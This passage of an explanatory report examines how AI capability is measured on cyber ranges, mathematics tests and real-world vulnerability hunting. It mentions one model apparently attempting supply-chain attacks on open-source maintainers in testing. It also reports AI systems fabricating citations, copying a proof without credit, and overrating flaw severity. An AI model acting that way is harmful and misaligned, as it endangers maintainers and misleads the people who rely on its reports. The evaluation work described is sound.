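| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | up to 100 million |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | median 73.1 million |

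GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues assumed for a professional in the ARTEMIS trial, $168 would pay for less than three hours of human work. Many headlines instead used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. One example is Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

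Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model with less than about a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any login details.

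The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these. A model can make a lot of noise over 15 hours on Zero Energy without penalty, whereas a security team might notice it within minutes and shut it out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, on the grounds that models may soon saturate contest tasks and ranges of passive, vulnerable systems. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

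Lack of internet access also held the models back, and a human operator or a better scaffold might have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling".

Zero Energy is the most difficult test in the programme, but the published accounts include no estimate of how long expert attackers would need. AISI also can't quantify how much harder it is than The Last Ones. Some coverage compared the five hours the model spent attacking the network with the five months AISI spent building it, but Thesis9 points out that these are different tasks.

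### Saturated tests

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, did not solve the Zero Energy range, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it fully. No model received an intermediate score, so the result shows that the newer model is better but not by how much. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

Complaints that AI was outgrowing security tests were already common by mid-2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) noted that the timing was awkward because American federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the leading models.

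Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why many people had thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had tested the stronger version on saturated benchmarks. Both models scored near the maximum on these, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop working attacks.

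Harder replacements haven't stayed useful for long either. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It still separated models clearly in May 2026, when Anthropic's *exploit evals* reported results on the benchmark's 41 environments. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

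Some tests still have room at the top. The security firm Irregular runs one called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware and sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

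Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Leaving aside the elite level, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy ones, though its differences are small enough to be chance. But in 2024 the human times in Cybench almost perfectly separated the tasks models could solve from those they couldn't, and these results show no sign of such a clean order. If human difficulty is becoming a worse guide to what AI systems can do, a horizon in human hours will become harder to interpret, even with many more long tasks and experts to time them.

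## Research problems in mathematics, unpublished and open

People write olympiad and FrontierMath problems as tests, but research problems come up during somebody's work, and nobody knows beforehand how long they will take to solve. Evaluators have given AI systems both unpublished problems, which a mathematician has solved but not yet made public, and open problems, which nobody has solved.

Graders can compare an AI's proof for an unpublished problem with a human proof that no model can have read. An open problem has no human proof, but a system that solves one has succeeded where everyone who tried before failed. Neither kind of problem can be used to measure how often humans succeed, because problems are selected by whether someone has already solved them. People therefore score 100% on unpublished problems and zero on open ones. A mathematician who solves perhaps a third of the questions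 they take up could supply problems for both tests, and neither score would reflect that rate.

### First Proof's trial run

In February 2026 a group of eleven mathematicians called First Proof posted ten unpublished problems online and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. The problems were lemmas, smaller theorems that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. AI systems together solved at least six, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. The public models that the organisers tried offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, as The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported. OpenAI used an unreleased model and first claimed six solutions, then five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

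Nobody formally graded the entries. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board and found some nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts to present. OpenAI also sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that this broke the project's rules. Picking the one sound proof out of several takes expertise, so OpenAI's count of five probably overstates what its model could do alone.

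### The June test

The organisers ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from fields as far apart as computability theory and stochastic differential equations. Each problem had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Four systems took part, all built on models that anyone could use. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at the ten problems, with no human input.

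ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ran on a single prompt. The other three were university scaffolds. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, mostly used GPT-5.5 Pro but could consult other companies' models. UCLA's scaffold also used GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, with two or three experts for each. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They put each solution in one of four categories:

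- **Essentially flawless:** any complaints are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** a few errors that a reader could readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- **Reject:** a strategy that nobody could clearly save.

The top two categories counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the fix.

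| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service left it with no answer to problem 6. ChatGPT passed that problem, so the organisers think ProofCouncil plausibly would have too, which would raise its score from six to seven. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the score as "six or seven". Technical trouble corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to Gemini, so its single pass is weak evidence about that model.

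UCLA's scaffold cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much and passed two problems that ChatGPT had failed. One was problem 5, on stochastic differential equations, where it took a different approach from the human proof and reached a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

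The referees had many complaints about how the systems credited earlier work. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had answered in a 2025 paper. Three systems solved it by adapting that paper's argument. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, even copying the labels on the diagrams' points, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected this solution at once if a person had submitted it. It passed because the organisers had told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible solution as "minor revisions" or better, however bad its citations. ProofCouncil's six passes therefore measure whether its mathematics was right, and by a journal's standards it would have had five at most.

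Other citations were false. On problem 4, for example, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem. The systems also tended to write out routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones, which makes a wrong proof slow to catch.

Even when a human solution exists, it can be unclear whether an AI has solved a problem. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The contributors had proved it for p up to 10^−46, and they suspect it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family that seems to be new, and found counterexamples for nearly all larger values. It missed the contributors' main idea, which was a connection to a known conjecture. Neither answer was complete, and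 it isn't obvious which was better.

### Human effort and AI success

Contributors also had to estimate how hard their problems were, usually by how long they had taken.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
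| 10, von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic differential equations | four to five weeks, by three people | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | four to five months, by two people | 2 of 3 |

The easiest problem for people was also the easiest for the systems, but the difficulty rankings differ after that. Problem 4 took Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of three or four working days, and no system came close to solving it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians months, yet the two systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro that answered it both produced essentially flawless proofs. Those months include work on a larger conjecture, so the table overstates the difficulty of problem 6, but probably not by enough to make it easier than problem 4.

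Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, explained the failures differently. She said the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). That fits problem 2, which Schwartz expected a good graduate student to solve fairly quickly with the earlier paper in hand, but perhaps only after years without it. How long a person needs depends heavily on what they have read, and a language model has been trained on far more text than any of the contributors has read.

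### Did the humans win?

Castelvecchi's article in *Nature* reported that the systems "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". This is right in one sense, since for three of the ten problems a mathematician had a proof and none of the four systems found one.

The human score of ten out of ten combines the results of ten separate groups of contributors, each of which worked on a question from its own research for as long as it needed, and no mathematician took the test itself. The contributors also submitted only questions they had managed to answer. If someone had instead collected ten problems that ProofCouncil had solved and given them to one mathematician for a day, the AI would have had a perfect score before the test began, and the headline result would have favored it.

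The selection process also worked against the systems. In April the contributors tried their candidate problems on several models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that went into the test. The organisers wanted to exclude problems that a standard method or closely related result would settle. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it removes some of the problems on which AI does best, and there was no similar screening for problems that people find easy.

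Probably no single mathematician could solve six of these ten problems in 24 hours. Problem 5 needed people from two specialties, because some contributors knew how to approach the main proof and others knew how to get the estimates it required. The contributors' pooled score is more comparable to the four systems' combined total of seven problems solved, though the people still had far more time.

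The June test also left out some of the strongest AI because the organisers accepted only public models. Google's Aletheia, which specialises in mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos couldn't take part. OpenAI was the only large company that entered. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi that it would have been good to test the companies' internal models to find out what the most advanced AI could do. But the restriction to public models made the test more useful to someone deciding whether to use a public chatbot in research.

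### The October follow-up

Four months later the organisers repeated the test with ten new problems, whose human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or more (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*). The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

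| System | Main models | Correct solutions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem now had a correct solution from at least one system. Costs had fallen too, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra on its own. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every submission.

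First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the table lists six. With only ten problems in each round, a gain of two is weak evidence of progress. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem in both rounds would solve at least two more in the second round about a quarter of the time. The lower cost, the longer proofs and the rapid progress on other mathematics tests make real improvement much more likely than that calculation suggests.

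A scaffold didn't always help. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model did by itself. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, so its answers were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, which were right on seven of ten. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the base models and prompts, but the entries also differed in other ways. For example, GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, and the other two apparently couldn't.

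Referees thought the citations had improved a lot but found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores for it.

Jiang and colleagues later ran their own scaffold, Ansatz, on the October problems, again with GPT-6 Astra. Ansatz solved eight within the initial time limit and a ninth after they lifted it. They had a second language model compare its results with the published answers, and they say this isn't a review of the proofs. Their nine solutions therefore aren't directly comparable to ProofCouncil's nine, which at least two experts had read.

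### Open problems with a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős applies some of the same controls to problems that nobody had solved. Its 68 conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of such problems, picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be good enough that a person who settled it could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

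Adamczewski and Bloom state every conjecture in Lean, and a model must write a complete Lean proof that the conjecture is true or false. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% means it settled two of the 68 conjectures. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is about 1% to 10%, so another model would have to settle quite a few more before we could conclude that it was better. The conjectures also aren't all independent. Three propose different answers to the same question, how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. A proof of the right answer would settle all three.

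By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. This figure is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because it counts any success by anyone, with any budget and any number of failed attempts. Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's large release that month. The 17 results show that many of the problems could be settled by an existing system, and that the small budget or the particular model kept the official score low.

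A second Epoch AI collection avoids percentages. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI retires an open problem once an AI system solves it, because later solutions wouldn't be discoveries. Epoch AI also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its checking programs could accept. For instance, a program may be able to confirm that an object has some property, but not that no such object exists. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, and a system that solved 60% of the problems might have reached it. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty by accepting disproofs.

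### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction.

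Interpreting the number 372 requires knowing how many problems the model was given. OpenAI said it was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results, and the success rate depends a good deal on which of its figures is used as the numerator.

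| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

All three rates are extraordinarily high for open problems, though they would be low for a benchmark. They can't be compared with a human rate, because mathematicians publish their successes and seldom list the problems they gave up on. Without those records, we can't tell whether a specialist who solves one in ten of the open problems they seriously attempt is doing very well or rather badly.

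The release claims results on 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, a success rate of at least 18%, about twice the overall rate. If the ranking is reasonably accurate, a problem's importance to mathematicians is a poor predictor of how hard it is for the model.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each success. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for every problem it solved or advanced. In August the company had announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covered problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At October's success rate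 of 9.3%, ten successes would take about 108 attempts, and each success would cost up to $21,500 with the failures included.

Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that count reflects a single day's reading. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The Lean proofs rule out most logical errors, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the August results.

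It also matters whether a problem was really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website had listed them as open, replied that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Finding one in an obscure paper is useful, but it is evidence that a model can search well, not that it has outdone past mathematicians.

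### Famous problems and the human part in them

Some results from 2026 settled questions that many able people had worked on. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which had stood for about 80 years. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove it and failed. While testing the model, OpenAI staff gave it the question, and the company describes the solution as autonomous.

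In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to the *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The human contribution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reported in September. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a version in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao describes it as the work of two mathematicians with heavy help from AI.

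The October release was much closer to a model working alone, since OpenAI says that one agent produced almost every result from one prompt. The best-known result is an exception. OpenAI said that its proof didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used much more computing. The result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all have a real part of 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The model proved in 199 pages that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width.

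These results are stronger evidence than a success on an obscure problem, because people had already made many serious attempts to solve the famous ones. They are also the most heavily selected evidence in the comparison. Companies chose the problems, decided how much to spend and announced the successes, and no one has published a list of failures for any of the famous problems.

### Mathematicians' judgements

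Mathematicians who read the October results disagreed about what they implied, although few disputed that the model had done something remarkable. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments within days. Tim Santens had thought of the result on the Riemann zeros as "complete science fiction" and expects research mathematics to change massively. Roman Sauer called the solutions to two almost unrelated problems deeply creative. Both used one of Sauer's favourite tricks, which is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field.

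Sauer's example can support either side of an argument about originality. The trick came from a person, and the model had presumably read about it. But nobody had managed to use it on those two problems, though anyone could have tried. Applying a method where its inventor never thought to use it is a large part of what mathematicians admire in each other.

Leech and colleagues were less impressed by the novelty of the proof about the Riemann zeros, whose main contribution is to make two existing methods work together. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole hypothesis. The two opinions are compatible, because a proof can contain few new ideas and still have been missed by every expert in the field for decades.

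The First Proof organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, doubt that proving things is the right measure of a mathematician. They argue that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important, but they have no proposal for testing it. In both of their graded rounds, a person had already noticed a question worth asking and stated it precisely. The same is true of the Erdős problems, and largely of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used. So none of these tests measure how well an AI system would choose what to work on.

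Abouzaid told Howlett about a case in which an AI system carried out a possible strategy that the contributors had seen but thought too tedious to pursue. Knowing which approaches are worth the trouble is also a form of mathematical expertise, but it becomes less valuable when a machine can try the tedious ones for a few dollars.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was enthusiastic about the October results but wanted human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics. Aaronson argued that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 solutions, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson found this absurd and compared it to G. H. Hardy asking who had told Ramanujan to prove his strange identities.

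## Vulnerabilities found in real software

An unnoticed flaw in software that people already use is the closest thing computer security has to an open problem. A flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about is called a zero-day vulnerability. AI systems now find many such flaws. But nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so the number a system finds can't be used to work out how many it missed.

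### How a suspected flaw becomes a confirmed one

People look for flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The finder normally sends the maintainers a private report, ideally with a test case that triggers the fault. The maintainers try to reproduce the fault and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. If so, they rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical, write a patch, and often publish an advisory with a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. By convention, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

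CVE counts are hard to compare because a single CVE number can cover many flaws. In one Firefox release, Mozilla put 316 internally reported flaws under three CVE numbers but gave three flaws reported by Anthropic a number each, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

Severity ratings also differ between projects. Mozilla rates a flaw high if normal browsing could trigger it and it shows certain signs of memory corruption. It usually doesn't check whether a working attack is possible. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations, are stricter. They increasingly treat far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, as curl's lead developer explained (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

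Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. HackerOne hosts these programmes and ranks the people who take part.

### XBOW's climb up the HackerOne ranking

In 2025 an automated penetration tester from the company XBOW ranked first on HackerOne's American leaderboard, ahead of thousands of human researchers. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, later reported that it also ranked first on the global leaderboards, and considered this proof that AI can match human-level security research. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* lists what happened to most of the tester's nearly 1,060 reports.

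| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the programme | 130 |
| Accepted as real but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of a known issue | 208 |
| Informative, with no fix required | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The programmes' owners accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 XBOW reports that had received a decision, which contradicts XBOW's statement that owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue. If duplicates count as real flaws, the share rises to 72%, and nearly a third of the real flaws XBOW reported were already known. Owners rated about a third of the previous 90 days' findings high or critical in severity.

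XBOW's software picked promising websites by scoring features such as login forms and signs of protection, although people helped it interpret the programmes' rules. Automated checks then tested each finding. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reported that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argued for fixed tests because language models are unreliable judges of whether a flaw is real. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

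Bounty rankings reward volume because credit adds up across reports, no matter how many sites the entrant examined. Suppose a person studies 20 websites closely and finds a flaw in ten, while a system scans 1,000 and finds a flaw in 50. The system earns five times as much credit, but it is only a tenth as likely to find a flaw on any given site. XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once. Its rank is therefore good evidence that it found many flaws companies cared about, but weak evidence that it would beat a good human tester on the same site.

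### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024. Its best-known discovery is a 2025 flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. Google's *A summer of security* calls the flaw critical, although its severity score of 7.2 out of 10 is "high" on the standard scale.

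Google Cloud credits both the Big Sleep agent and Google's threat analysts, who supplied the lead after seeing signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw. Techzine reported that the analysts couldn't identify the flaw themselves but Big Sleep could. Because both were looking for the same flaw, this compares AI with experts more directly than most field results do. It is a single case, though, and the attackers had found the flaw before Big Sleep did.

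### The 2026 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI released a scanner called Codex Security. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in 30 days it examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one serious finding per 106 commits, by the tool's own rating. OpenAI also listed 14 CVEs from flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Dividing the CVEs by the findings wouldn't give a confirmation rate, because maintainers often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE.

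Anthropic has published much more detail about its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. In the first month, about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public count of the results from all its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

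| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates and prioritized those that looked most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that reached maintainers had not gone through the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

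The model's severity ratings were too high. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with the rating for 62.4% of them. Maintainers disagreed with the model, if anything, slightly more often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis from the security company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers' ratings come mostly from published advisories, so if serious flaws are more likely to get an advisory, the maintainers' true figure is even lower.

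Garrity also doubted the confirmation rate, because Anthropic's public ledger then listed 245 findings as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. But many of the withdrawn findings may be real, because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if the flaw was already known or if someone edits the details.

The number of patches is harder to inflate. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. At the time 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, had patches, according to the dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November the share had risen to 12%. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each report and releases the details of a flaw once its disclosure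 window closes. Anyone can then use the fingerprint to check that the report hasn't changed, but not to check whether it was correct.

The patch rate can be low even when the flaws are real. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used another Claude model to fix their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Firefox

Mozilla had the staff to handle what the models found. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files in February 2026 and produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of these as security flaws, 14 of them high-severity. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

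Anthropic described this as more than ten times what the older model had found. But Mozilla had meanwhile built its own software to direct the models, run test cases and discard findings that it couldn't reproduce, and it credits both the better models and the better techniques for the increase. Mozilla hasn't published a count of rejected Mythos reports, so readers can't compare the two models' accuracy.

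People still did much of the work. Mozilla's staff helped choose which files to scan, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla does not say how much the scans or this labour cost.

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI models in Mozilla's own pipeline found roughly 345 of them. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found about 37 more with other techniques, such as fuzzing. These numbers are strong evidence that AI has made finding flaws far more productive. They don't measure AI against people, because no human team searched the same files with a similar budget.

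### What curl's maintainers received

The curl project has an unusually long public record of the AI-generated reports it receives. In July 2025, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI "slop", plausible-looking reports of problems that didn't exist. Only about 5% of all submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Experts had to spend time checking false reports that took almost no effort to write.

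In its report on a talk, LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, described several remedies that Stenberg tried. A form asking reporters to declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. The curl project closed its bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the reward for bad reports (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

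In May, Mythos Preview scanned curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one and rated it low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

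By autumn Stenberg was complaining instead about the large number of long, mostly accurate reports, every one of which involved AI. Slop had practically disappeared since the spring. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its bounty had found in more than six years. The maintainers were so overloaded that on 26 October they began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly so that others could help.

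In November another Anthropic scan reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers classified five as vulnerabilities, all low-severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The last report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

Of the 45 reports, 91% identified a real fault, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. This may partly explain why Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate differs from some maintainers' experience. A reviewer can reproduce a fault and reasonably call it valid, while the people who know the program see that no attacker could use it. The 11% isn't typical of Anthropic's findings as a whole, because Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and curl had recently raised its standards.

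### "Missed for decades"

Some of the flaws AI models found were very old, including one that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. The age of these flaws does not by itself show that the models are better than all the experts who worked on the code during that time.

An old flaw is by definition one that people missed, so people score zero on old flaws, just as they do on open problems in mathematics. The flaws they did find have been fixed and are no longer in the code. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws. Experts find and fix 90 of them over 20 years, and then an AI system finds five of the remaining ten. The experts score zero on those five, even though they found 18 times as many flaws as the system. The system may well have been able to find most of the 90 too, but nobody tested it on the old code.

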